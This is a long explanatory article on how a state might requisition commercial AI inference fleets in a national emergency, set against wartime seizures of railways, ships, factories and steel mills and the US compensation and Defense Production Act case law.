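# State requisition of commercial AI inference capacity in a national emergency

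## Serving fleets and the ways a state can take them

In a state requisition of commercial AI inference capacity, a government in an emergency compels companies to give up computing power that they use to run AI models for their customers. A requisition can take property or only its use, and the government normally pays. Governments requisitioned railways, ships and factories in both world wars, and since 1950 the United States has had the Defense Production Act, a statute for directing private industry toward defence. Computing power is a newer target for such powers. In early 2026 the US Department of War, or Pentagon, clashed with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, that dispute made the public aware of a question that specialists had mostly discussed among themselves, namely when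 a government would decide that an AI company is too important to stay in private hands.

### What a serving fleet consists of

A company trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, using large amounts of data. Inference comes after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the process in which an AI generates outputs from a given input, applying what it learnt in training. An AI system performs inference whenever it writes a chatbot reply or a line of code for a customer.

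Doing this for many customers at once is called serving. *WarmServe* (2025), a paper on serving software, describes how a client sends a prompt to a serving engine, which runs the model and streams the answer back. The model first reads the prompt (prefill), then writes the answer piece by piece (decoding). Large models usually take up several chips, and the engine handles many requests in one batch to keep those chips busy. Big clusters run tens or even hundreds of copies of a model side by side. *A Predictive and Synergistic Two-Layer Scheduling Framework for LLM Serving* (2025) explains that a router spreads incoming requests across these copies.

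A serving fleet is the chips, servers and data centres that a company uses to run models for customers. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) define the basic unit as a computer with one or more trays of AI chips attached to a host tray of ordinary processors and memory. These computers are connected by networks and depend on cooling and power conversion. Google also keeps reserve machines, which may be idle at any given moment, to handle traffic spikes or failures elsewhere. Taking these machines would make the service less reliable for its remaining users, though a government in a hurry might see them as spare capacity.

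A fleet of 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, at 72 chips to a rack, would fill about 1,400 racks. Each rack is a little over two metres tall, draws more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. The whole fleet would draw about 290 megawatts at peak, based on Epoch AI's factors for the extra power that servers, network equipment and cooling draw on top of the chips. It would cost roughly $8 billion, at the $44 billion per gigawatt of server power given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one Blackwell chip of this type as about 2.5 H100s,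 so the fleet would equal some 250,000 H100-equivalents.

Technicians replace failed parts, and engineers load the models and tune the software. A state would need these people as well as the machines to run the models.

### Who holds which part

Suppose a cloud company owns the 100,000 chips and runs the buildings. An AI company rents all the chips, owns the models and employs the people who serve them. Its customers have contracts for a service, and their data passes through the machines.

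AI developers often rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google and Meta both own chips and develop AI. Developers can also rent from competitors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by its rival xAI.

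Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as their own products, on machines they run themselves. Epoch AI notes that the developer may lack operational control over those machines and so be unable to move them to research. An order addressed only to the developer might not cover them.

### Why a state would want an existing fleet

The case for requisition rests largely on how long a government would take to build its own data centre. Epoch AI gives a build time of around two years for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The large American sites it tracks take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out a building and installing its racks and network takes about 150 days after the roof is on. A grid connection can take longer than the building. The World Economic Forum (2026) puts it at four to ten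 years in many regions, compared with two to three years to plan and build the data centre itself. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, also expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last at least through the end of 2027.

Colossus 1 complicates this argument. xAI reportedly built it in 122 days, after hearing that the job would take two years. A government that waived permits and paid whatever was asked might build a site the size of the imagined fleet as quickly if it had the chips, but new chips come from the same production lines that supply the companies. Taking an existing fleet therefore probably saves between a few months and a few years, which is a lot in a war but may not justify the disruption in a crisis that builds slowly.

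### Defence work and AI research

A state could put a captured fleet to two quite different uses.

A state could use a requisitioned fleet to run models for defence, intelligence or cyber work. The machines would still run models, and the technical change is modest, since operators only load the parameters of whichever model the new users need. The Cairo Review relays reports from June 2026 suggesting that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's model Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. That work required no requisition, but a state could use requisitioned machines for the same purpose. Distance would add little delay. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a long answer. Secrecy would be harder, because a large data centre's cooling equipment shows up on satellite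 images, and the IEA notes that data centres have already become targets in conflict zones.

The state could instead redirect the chips to AI research, which includes running experiments, training new models, and running AI agents that do research themselves. Those agents run by inference, so a serving fleet can host them with little conversion. Training needs a more capable network between the chips. Chips tuned for inference also suit some research tasks better than others. Even within inference, Elsworth and colleagues describe how operators may put prefill and decoding on separate chips and optimise each set for its own computation.

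Redirecting a serving fleet to research increases research compute, while using it for defence work adds none and may reduce it. Suppose the AI company has 100,000 chips for research in addition to the 100,000 that serve customers. An even split is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power about equally between research and inference. Moving the whole serving fleet to research would double the company's research compute, and a project that gave one research team the serving chips of several companies would more than double that team's compute. If the Pentagon instead asked for 30,000 chips for defence work and the company didn't want to cut off paying customers, it would probably take them from research. A government that seized a fleet to run more cyber operations could therefore slow the development of the next model. Only redirecting chips to research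 can produce a research jump, a sudden rise in AI capability that follows a sudden rise in research compute.

### From purchase to nationalization

State action comes in degrees of force. In the table below the government wants 30,000 of the 100,000 chips.

| Step | Who owns the chips | Who operates them | Who pays | Existing customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | Cloud company | Cloud and AI companies | Government, at an agreed price | Keep their service; the government gets what is free |
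| Rated order | Cloud company | Cloud and AI companies | Government, at the contract price | Wait, or get slower service, where the 30,000 chips were theirs |
| Compelled acceptance | Cloud company | Cloud and AI companies, willing or not | Government, under the contract it imposes | Lose capacity as under a rated order |
| Allocation | Cloud company | Cloud and AI companies, within shares the government sets | Whoever receives the capacity | Get the share set for their group, possibly nothing |
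| Requisition of use | Cloud company | Company staff under government orders, or the government's own | Government, as compensation for the lost use | Lose the 30,000 chips until the state returns them |
| Seizure of management | Cloud company | A government manager over the existing staff | Revenue covers running costs as far as it goes; government owes compensation | Depend on the manager's decisions, for all 100,000 chips |
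| Nationalization | The state | The state, probably with the same staff | Government buys out the owners, then carries the costs | Become customers of the state, or lose the service |

The government can rent computing time or buy chips without compelling anyone. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that the Act already lets the president buy chips for a public cloud. Money may not be enough when supply is tight; in May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that chip rental prices had risen about 30% that year. Customer contracts also slow the release of capacity, because even a willing cloud company still owes its tenants the chips it has promised them.

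A rated order gets around that obstacle, since the supplier must fill it before its other customers' orders. A commentary published by both Lawfare and the Institute for Law & AI describes this power as the Act's workhorse, regularly used for defence procurement, including software and IT services. Compelled acceptance lets the government make a company take an order it would otherwise refuse. An AI company might, for example, be willing to sell the army a translation service but not to run anything connected with weapons. According to the commentary, compelled acceptance and allocation go much further than priority.

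Under allocation, the government could assign 30,000 chips to defence agencies and 20,000 to hospitals and grid operators, and leave the other 50,000 to the market, without buying any computing time itself. The US government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, and both the Trump and Biden administrations used the power for medical supplies, vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that allocation might be better left until an emergency. Unlike copper, unused computing time can't be stored, so an allocation would have to specify hours and dates, and probably which models run.

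Under requisition of use, the state takes the chips temporarily and owes compensation, rather than placing an order under a contract. The parties may still be disputing the amount long after the state returns the chips. The 30,000 chips come without the AI company's models, so a defence agency would need to obtain a model separately, by agreement or by a second requisition. A research project with its own models and staff would need only the chips to start work.

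What the state gains by seizing management depends on which company it seizes. If it takes over the AI company, it gains the models and the researchers, but only a lease on the 100,000 chips. If it takes over the cloud company, it controls the chips and the buildings, along with the machines used by every other tenant, most of whom have nothing to do with the emergency. Seizing a vertically integrated company like Google would spare the state this choice, but it would also put the state in charge of a search engine and an advertising business.

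Nationalization makes control permanent but seems to add little else for a government that needs computing power this month, since owning the chips does not make them faster. The Cairo Review says a direct takeover would raise compensation, governance, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional questions, few of which could be settled quickly. It treats formal seizure as the most extreme in a range of measures and expects Washington to proceed in stages, from mandatory reporting, through conditions on training and release, to government-directed allocation of capacity and priority access to hardware and power. In its view, outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if those stages fail or a crisis intervenes. This is one commentator's forecast, but the incentives in the table support it. A government that can get the 30,000 chips it needs with a rated order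 has little reason to take on the other 70,000, their customers and the electricity bill.

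## Railways, ships and factories taken in wartime, 1917 to 1949

The American and British governments used most of the steps between ordinary purchase and nationalization during the two world wars, and some American owners were still arguing about payment in the 1950s. These takeovers give a rough idea of how much output a state gains by taking over a working business, and they produced much of the American law on what the state then owes.

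### Railways, telephone lines and half-built ships

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917 and at first bought what it needed. The Army and the Navy bid against each other for supplies and factory space, and the supply bureaus forced up prices, according to a history published by the U.S. Army. The railways were in worse trouble. Some 441 companies owned the country's 260,000 miles of line, and thousands of loaded freight cars stood waiting near the Atlantic ports. Five railway executives tried to coordinate the traffic through a voluntary board, but antitrust law hindered them, and government departments kept demanding priority for their own shipments.

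President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways at the end of December 1917 under a clause in the Army Appropriations Act of 1916 that let the president take possession of transport systems in wartime. Historians often call this nationalization, although the shareholders kept their title and the government took over only management. Three months later, Congress passed the Federal Control Act, which set each company's yearly payment at its average operating income over the previous three years. The government also promised to return the property within 21 months of a peace treaty, in at least as good a condition as when it was taken.

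The new Railroad Administration kept most of the companies' staff and many of their managers. It cut more than 250 passenger trains from eastern schedules to make room for freight, let companies run over each other's tracks, and sent empty box cars to the wheat regions. Total freight traffic in 1918 was only a few per cent higher than in 1917, so the gain came mostly from moving urgent goods first. The Administration raised wages, and higher rates did not cover the cost. By the time the owners got their railways back in March 1920, the Treasury had met a deficit of more than a billion dollars.

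AI serving fleets would probably gain less from this kind of pooling than the railways did. A blocked terminal in Chicago held up trains from many railways, but congestion in one company's data centre does little to slow another's. Five companies also already own most of the chips.

Wilson took over the telephone and telegraph systems on 31 July 1918, under a joint resolution that Congress had passed two weeks earlier, and the Post Office ran them for a year. Company managers stayed in their jobs, and the government agreed to cover the Bell system's interest and usual dividends. In some ways this is the closest early parallel to requisitioning AI inference capacity, since the state took over a live network with millions of customers and kept serving them. But the war ended after little more than three months of federal control, and subscribers mainly noticed higher charges. Control seems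 to have given the government nothing that priority for military calls would not have.

The shipyards are a stronger case for requisition. On 3 August 1917 the government's Emergency Fleet Corporation requisitioned all 431 steel ships above 2,500 tons then under construction in American yards, many of them on order for British and Norwegian buyers. The yards went on building under the same managers, now for the government. New yards took much longer. Hog Island near Philadelphia, the largest, delivered its first ship in December 1918, a month after the armistice. The requisition did not add to the world's shipping, because the ships would have been built and sailed anyway, but it gave the United States control of them while the war was still on. Similarly, a state that takes existing chips because new data centres would come too late gains control of computing capacity sooner but does not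 add to the world's supply.

Norwegian buyers demanded payment for the contracts they had lost. In 1922 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded them about $12 million.

### From priority ratings to the Controlled Materials Plan

In 1940 and 1941 the American government relied on priority ratings, the ancestor of today's rated orders. An agency such as the Army-Navy Munitions Board gave each contract a letter from A to C and a number from 1 to 10, and manufacturers had to finish higher-rated work first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how this system failed. Officials could avoid blame for late deliveries by rating everything A-1. Main contractors, who could pass ratings on to their suppliers, also marked everything A-1. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ratings, up to AAA. During the summer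 and autumn of 1942 scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, stopped briefly because materials had run out.

A rating determines which orders are filled first, but it doesn't reduce the total ordered. Suppose five agencies each place a top-rated order for 30,000 chips in the fleet of 100,000. The orders add up to 150,000, and the ratings give the operator no way to choose which ones to leave unfilled, so somebody has to decide how much each agency gets.

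The War Production Board, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in January 1942, first tried to allocate raw materials manufacturer by manufacturer. Under its Production Requirements Plan, each firm reported its contracts and its stocks of raw materials, and the Board decided how much the firm could buy. The plan covered a long list of materials. The Board had too few people to run it, and some of its officials opposed it.

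In November 1942 the Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. The War Department, the Navy and other "claimant agencies" stated how much of each metal they needed. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. Each agency trimmed its programme to fit, then divided its allotment among its main contractors by issuing numbers that worked as ration tickets. Contractors passed the numbers down the supply chain with their orders to the mills, which had to honour them. Violators risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. Makers of common parts, who sold to many kinds of firms, got their numbers directly from the Board.

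The agencies always asked for more than was available. In one quarter they requested 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, more than the Board expected the mills to produce. The number of claimants also grew, from seven at the start to fourteen that August (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943).

Many historians credit the plan with the large increase in American war production. Eliot Janeway, whose 1951 book shaped most later accounts, noted that munitions output rose from about $30 billion in 1942 to just under $60 billion in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think that Janeway and his followers, including Rockoff himself, were wrong to credit the plan. It started on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory only in July, when the government was already beginning to cut munitions production. They think that weapons were slow to arrive because factories took time to build, and that the market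 did much of the coordinating. They also see the plan as a retreat from central control, since it let the agencies and contractors divide up what they received.

Their point about timing is hard to answer. Perhaps the plan had an effect before it started, because some agencies scaled back their own plans once they knew that rationing was coming, but that could hardly explain a doubling. Recruitment probably caused part of the delay. The files that Ferdinand Eberstadt, the investment banker behind the plan, left on it are almost entirely about staffing, and people who knew materials control and would move to Washington were evidently very hard to find. A government that wanted to ration computing time at short notice would have the same problem, and the people it needed would mostly work for the companies whose capacity it was rationing.

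The Board stopped civilian car production in February 1942, which freed workers and steel as well as factories. The car companies kept their plants and managers and took war contracts, and over the whole war they made roughly a fifth of American military output. Conversion took months because car production lines needed new tools to build tanks or aircraft engines. Switching a chip from a customer's model to the army's mostly means loading different software, so a similar halt to commercial inference could free capacity much faster.

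Most of the extra wartime output came from private companies working under contract, often in state-funded plants, and very little came from compulsory takeover. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* explains that the government paid for defence plants, equipment and tooling, then turned them over to private firms to run. It puts the rise in manufactured output between 1940 and 1944 at 300%.

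### Montgomery Ward and the coal mines

Roosevelt seized businesses, usually to end a labour dispute. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, count more than four dozen such seizures during the Second World War, mostly of firms that made war materials. In the Smith-Connally Act of June 1943, Congress expressly authorised the president to take immediate possession of any plant, mine or facility equipped to produce articles or materials that the war effort might require. The Act's sponsors were responding to strikes. The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* reports 1,200 between December 1941 and late summer 1942.

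Montgomery Ward was an odd target for such a law. It was a mail-order company with 600 stores, 78,000 employees and 30 million customers, and it sold American farmers a fifth of the manufactured goods they bought. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, hated unions. In 1942 he accepted a union agreement at the company's Chicago warehouse only after Roosevelt personally ordered him to, and a year later he refused to renew it. His lawyers argued that the company's main business had nothing to do with the war. Attorney General Francis Biddle pointed out that the company had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings by claiming to be essential to the war effort. The government may one day make a similar argument against AI companies that tell Washington how much national security depends on them.

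The union at Montgomery Ward struck on 12 April 1944, and on 25 April Roosevelt ordered the commerce secretary to seize the company's Chicago properties. The war secretary, Henry Stimson, had protested that soldiers should not end up selling underwear in a shop, but soldiers went in anyway. On 27 April the company's chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to leave his office and said "to hell with government". He called the attorney general, Francis Biddle, a "New Dealer" as two soldiers carried him out. A photograph of his removal appeared on front pages across the country.

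The government gave the business back within two weeks. About 60% of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake, it was an election year, and Congress had begun to investigate. Avery had also kept managing most of the company by telephone, so removing him from the building had achieved little.

Avery still would not accept the government's labour rulings. After a strike in Detroit in December 1944, the government seized the company's operations in nine cities. In a statement reproduced by The American Presidency Project, Roosevelt accused Avery of waging a "bitter fight" against the unions throughout the war. He added that the War Department had been running one of the company's factories, in Springfield, Illinois, since May. This time the government kept control until October 1945.

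A federal district court ruled against the second seizure. An appeals court reversed that decision, reading "production" in the statute to include handling and transporting goods. The owner of a serving fleet might raise a similar objection, that it runs a service and produces no articles, but the appeals court's ruling suggests that judges may read such a statute broadly in wartime. The Supreme Court never settled the point because the government returned the properties before the Court could hear the case. Biddle had also claimed that the president could act under the Constitution without any statute. President Harry Truman's lawyers made the same argument in the steel seizure case of 1952 and lost.

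The coal seizures were far larger but changed much less at the mines. On 1 May 1943 the interior secretary took possession of most of the country's mines to head off a national strike. Mine officials had to agree to work as government agents, every mine had to fly the American flag, and placards read "United States Property!", but otherwise the same managers supervised the same miners.

Truman seized the soft-coal mines again in 1946. The Justice Department (1947) told the Supreme Court that 400,000 soft-coal miners dug about 12.5 million tons in a normal week and that their coal supplied some 43% of the country's energy. The miners struck against the government and stayed out for 17 days after a court issued a restraining order. According to EBSCO's *United States v. United Mine Workers*, the Supreme Court allowed such injunctions because the government was now the employer. One dissenting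 judge, quoted in the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest*, thought that the dispute was still a private one between operators and miners despite the seizure.

Seizure therefore gave the state a legal means of fighting a strike, though it worked slowly. It would work less well on AI engineers, because they are fewer and harder to replace than miners and could still resign if ordered not to strike.

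### British ships

Britain took wider powers under the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act of 1939, which Parliament extended in May 1940 to let the government require people to place themselves, their services and their property at its disposal. Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in 1944, but Congress did not pass one.

In the first year of the war the British government requisitioned the use of almost the whole ocean-going merchant fleet, while the owners kept title to the ships. Owners generally continued to crew and maintain their ships as managers for the government, and officials chose the cargoes and routes. A data centre under requisition of use could run in much the same way, with the cloud company's technicians still at work and a ministry deciding which jobs to run.

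Under the Compensation (Defence) Act of 1939, the owner of a requisitioned ship received reasonable hire for its use, the cost of damage beyond fair wear and tear, and the ship's value if it sank. During the First World War, the army had taken over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London, and the Crown had denied that the owners had a legal right to compensation. The House of Lords ruled against the Crown in 1920.

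Requisition let the government fill the available cargo space with food and steel instead of whatever paid best, but it did not add any ships. Submarines sank a great many and forced the rest onto longer routes, and by 1942 imports had fallen to around half their pre-war weight.

### Rent, lost customers and operating losses

American owners rely on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. When the government takes a building permanently, just compensation is normally the building's market value. A temporary taking is harder to value, because the owner gets the property back but may have suffered losses that ordinary rent does not cover.

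The Supreme Court considered how to compensate a tenant for a temporary taking in United States v. General Motors Corp. (1945). General Motors stored car parts in a Chicago warehouse that it held on a twenty-year lease. In June 1942 the government condemned about 93,000 square feet of it for a year, and the company cleared the space in eleven days. A jury awarded $38,597.86, roughly the ordinary rent for the empty space. General Motors said that it had spent more than $46,000 on moving out and lost fixtures worth more than $31,000. It also still owed its landlord about $40,000 for the year.

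The Court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that if the government owed only the long-term rent, it could take property for short periods and leave the owner with most of the cost. The proper measure was the price a long-term tenant would have charged to sublet a building in use to a temporary occupier. That price would allow for the expense of moving out, so General Motors could present evidence of it. The government also had to pay for ruined fixtures, but the Court refused to count lost goodwill or damage to the business. In a footnote, it declined to decide whether the government could condemn a service, such as heat and light, rather than property. An order for computing time could involve either, depending on whether the state takes the machines or demands their output.

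The Supreme Court considered lost customers again in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). In November 1942 the Army took over a family laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, to wash soldiers' clothes. Most of the 180 employees stayed, as did one of the three brothers who were the main shareholders, who worked as operating manager. The company kept its delivery equipment but had to stop serving the public because it had no plant. The Army returned the laundry in March 1946. The jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent, which covered taxes, insurance, normal depreciation and a return on the physical assets, plus $45,776.03 for unusual damage to the plant and machinery. It awarded nothing for the loss of customers, although the company said it had lost all of them.

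The company first asked for the difference between the property's market value when the Army took it and its value on return. The Court rejected this. Everyone had known that the taking was temporary, so rent was the natural measure. Under the company's method, an owner whose property kept its value would get nothing for years of lost use.

The Court then considered compensation for the customers, starting from the rule that the government pays for value that one owner could transfer to another. It doesn't pay for an owner's personal attachment, and what the government gains from the property doesn't affect the amount. A buyer of a laundry would pay extra for loyal customers, so they can have transferable value. Courts nevertheless award nothing for them when the government takes a site permanently, because the owner can usually move the business and keep its customers.

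Kimball could not move its business elsewhere. The Army renewed its occupation a year at a time, and the family's money remained tied up in the plant. If they had opened a second laundry, they might later have had two and been unable to run both at a profit. They also could not sensibly have sold their customer base for a few years and then taken it back. The Court decided, five to four, that the Army had in effect taken the customer base along with the building, although it never served those customers, and had to pay what the temporary use of that customer base was worth.

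The Court left the sum to the trial court but suggested ways to calculate it. One was to look for earnings above a normal return on the physical assets. The laundry had earned an average of $39,375 a year, and a government expert valued its property at $455,000. If 6% is a normal return, the property should have earned $27,300, which leaves about $12,000 a year for goodwill, or some $40,000 over the forty months of occupation before discounting. But the company valued the property at about $650,000, and 6% of that is $39,000, which leaves almost nothing. Under this method, the higher an owner values the physical assets, the less it can claim for goodwill. The Court also allowed other evidence, such as gross income and past spending on winning new business, but it insisted on solid proof. It capped the payment at the value of the customers during the taking, which did not clearly cover trade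 that failed to return afterwards.

Justice William Douglas and three colleagues objected that the Army had wanted a laundry for soldiers and had no use for the company's customers. The vote was close, but the decision has lasted, and OpenJurist, a database of court opinions, lists 956 later decisions that cite it. The Supreme Court has since ruled that a payment for temporarily taking business facilities is taxable as ordinary income, which fits the idea that the payment is a kind of rent.

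Courts also had to decide who bears the losses when the government runs a business that loses money. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co* (1951), a mine owner claimed the $36,128.96 that its mine had lost between May and October 1943. A lower court had awarded $2,241.26, the part it attributed to government operation, mainly a wage increase that the War Labor Board had recommended. The Supreme Court upheld this sum, but the five justices in the majority disagreed about the reason. Four said that the government had become the proprietor and should normally take the profits and bear the losses. Justice Stanley Reed would have charged the government only with losses that its own acts had caused. He worried about what the government would have to pay if it seized railways and mines that had lost money for years. The other four justices would have paid Pewee nothing. A company that sells AI services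 below cost could not be sure from this decision that the Treasury would bear its losses under government management.

### How far the laundry resembles a serving fleet

An AI serving fleet is a working business with regular customers, and a state might well take it for a limited time and keep the staff, as the United States did with the laundry in Kimball. The rent should be easier to set than it was there, because companies often rent chips to each other and courts prefer to use market prices. But an emergency pushes those prices up. In United States v. Cors (1949), the Supreme Court refused to let the owner of a requisitioned tugboat benefit from the part of a price rise that the government's own demand had caused. A cloud company might therefore receive less than the market rate at the time the state takes its chips.

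Depreciation matters much more for chips than for washing machines. Suppose, for illustration, that the $8 billion fleet loses a fifth of its original value each year. After forty months in government hands, the length of time the Army kept the Kimball laundry, two-thirds of the value would be gone, and the owner would get back hardware that rivals had already replaced. A rent that includes normal depreciation, as the Kimball jury's did, would cover this loss in principle, but depreciation would then make up a large part of the rent, and the government and the owner would fight over the rate.

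The comparison is weakest on the loss of customers. Kimball won because it had lost its whole plant and could only wait. If the state takes 30,000 of the 100,000 chips, the AI company is still in business, though with slower service and some angry customers. That is closer to General Motors, which lost a warehouse and got nothing for goodwill. The company would have a better claim if it lost all its chips, especially if there were a shortage of chips to rent elsewhere. But the payment would cover only the period of the taking, and much of the damage may come after the chips are returned, because a rival's model can overtake the company's in a few months. The company would also have no claim on what the state gained, even if a research project on its chips had produced a much better model.

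General Motors was a tenant, as an AI company that rents its chips would be. Both the AI company and the cloud company that owns the chips could claim compensation, and the lease would largely decide how they share it. The AI company's customers are in a much weaker position. In 1917 the government requisitioned all the steel plate that one mill would make in the following year. Another company, Omnia, had a contract to buy some of it below the market price. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had taken the steel and not Omnia's contract, so Omnia got nothing. The Norwegian shipbuyers did better because their government took their claims to an international tribunal.

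A state can sometimes also avoid paying the owner. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close, hoping the miners would move to copper. The mine owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the Board had stopped them from operating but had not taken their mines, so the government owed nothing. By that reasoning, forbidding an AI company to serve certain customers could cost the Treasury much less than taking its chips, even if the government then bought most of the freed capacity at the ordinary price.

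## The Defense Production Act and the steel seizure case, 1950 to 1953

When the Korean War began in June 1950, most of the federal government's economic controls from the Second World War had expired. President Truman asked Congress for new ones in July, and in September it passed the Defense Production Act. Many of the Act's provisions followed the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, according to the *Statement of Luke A. Nicastro* (2024), a Congressional Research Service analyst's testimony to the House of Representatives. Congress also added price and wage controls, which Truman had not requested. Congress has since dropped four of the Act's seven original titles.

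| Title | Power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put defence orders first; allocate materials and facilities | Kept |
| II | Requisition property | Ended 30 June 1953 |
| III | Lend, buy and subsidise to expand production | Kept |
| IV | Set price and wage ceilings | Ended 30 April 1953 |
| V | Settle labour disputes | Ended 30 April 1953 |
| VI | Limit consumer and property credit | Ended 30 June 1953 |
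| VII | Definitions, information gathering, voluntary agreements with industry | Kept |

Title II would have covered almost everything in a serving fleet. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act* describes it as authority to requisition materials, property and facilities for national defence. The president first had to determine that defence needed the property immediately, that no other source could meet the need, and that he had tried every other way of getting it on fair terms. He could then take the property or only its use. An owner who thought the payment too low received three-quarters of it at once and could sue for the rest. In 1951 Congress extended the title to land and buildings. Under the extended title, a president could take 30,000 chips from a data centre, or the whole building, without having to settle whether computing time is a product or a service.

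### Truman and the steel mills

The steelworkers' contracts ran out at the end of 1951. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which recommended a raise in March 1952. The companies refused to pay it unless the government let them charge more for steel than its price controls allowed, and the union called a national strike for 9 April.

Truman could have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which lets a court halt a strike for up to 80 days in a national emergency. But Congress had passed that law over his veto, and the union had already worked for 99 days without a contract. Instead, a few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the government. Truman's order cited no specific statute. He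 reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

In the district court, a government lawyer told Judge David Pine that only elections and impeachment limited the president's power in an emergency. Pine ordered the government to give back the mills. The Supreme Court took the case within days and ruled against Truman by six votes to three in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer on 2 June 1952.

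Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes let the president take property, but the government admitted that it had met the conditions of neither. It called the procedure in Title II "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed a seizure only after a company had failed to fill a government order placed under that section, and the government had placed no such orders with the mills. Congress had also considered a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947 and voted it down. Black did not accept that the president's constitutional command of the armed forces let him take over factories at home to keep them producing.

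Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than Black's, and courts still use it to judge presidential power. He set out three situations:

- When a president acts with the approval of Congress, express or implied, he has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate. Courts will rarely stop him.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory.
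- When he acts against the will of Congress, express or implied, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group, because Taft–Hartley, Title II and section 18 each offered a procedure and Truman had followed none of them. Justice Tom Clark thought that a president might seize property in a grave emergency if Congress had been silent, but had to follow any procedure Congress had laid down. Justice William Douglas reasoned that only Congress can authorise a taking, because only Congress can raise the funds to compensate the owner. Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two colleagues dissented, arguing that Truman was keeping up military programmes that Congress had approved and funded, and only until Congress could decide what to do.

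The steelworkers walked out on the day of the decision and stayed out for 53 days.

A year later, the *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* terminated Title II at the close of 30 June, four weeks before the Korean armistice. The *Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2009* formally repealed it. Since 1953 the Act has contained no general power to take property.

A president who seized a company's serving fleet by executive order today, without statutory authority, would therefore be at least as legally vulnerable as Truman was. The company would argue that Congress once granted this power and then withdrew it, which puts the seizure at Jackson's "lowest ebb" of presidential power. The government could answer that Congress let a wartime measure lapse and later repealed the expired text, without forbidding seizures. That answer has some support, because in 1981 the Supreme Court upheld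 presidential orders settling claims against Iran partly on the ground that Congress had long tolerated such settlements. But Congress has tolerated no comparable series of factory seizures since 1952, and the Youngstown majority treated even Congress's refusal to grant the power in 1947 as evidence against Truman. The government would have a much stronger case with an order under the Act, because Congress would have authorized it, provided that the order stayed within Title I.

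### What Title I lets a president order

The main powers are in section 101, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4511 as *Priority in contracts and orders*. The president can require companies to perform contracts or orders that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others. The word "deems" leaves courts little room to second-guess him. The power does not cover employment contracts, so he can put an order for computing time ahead of other orders but cannot make an engineer take a job.

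To secure that priority, he can also require any person he finds capable of performing an order to accept it. It is unclear how far this power goes. Government agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have held that they can make a company supply things it does not ordinarily produce. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026) reports that James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge, thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly. Rozenshtein adds that courts have grown wary of finding vast powers in vague statutes. The Supreme Court used that reasoning to strike down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

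How easily the government can defend an order for computing power depends largely on which company receives it. A cloud company already rents out chips by the hour, so an order for 30,000 of them is for its usual product in an unusual quantity. An AI company sells answers from its models, so an order for more answers is easy to defend. An order for the chips it rents, or for its models' parameters, is harder to defend because the company has probably never sold either.

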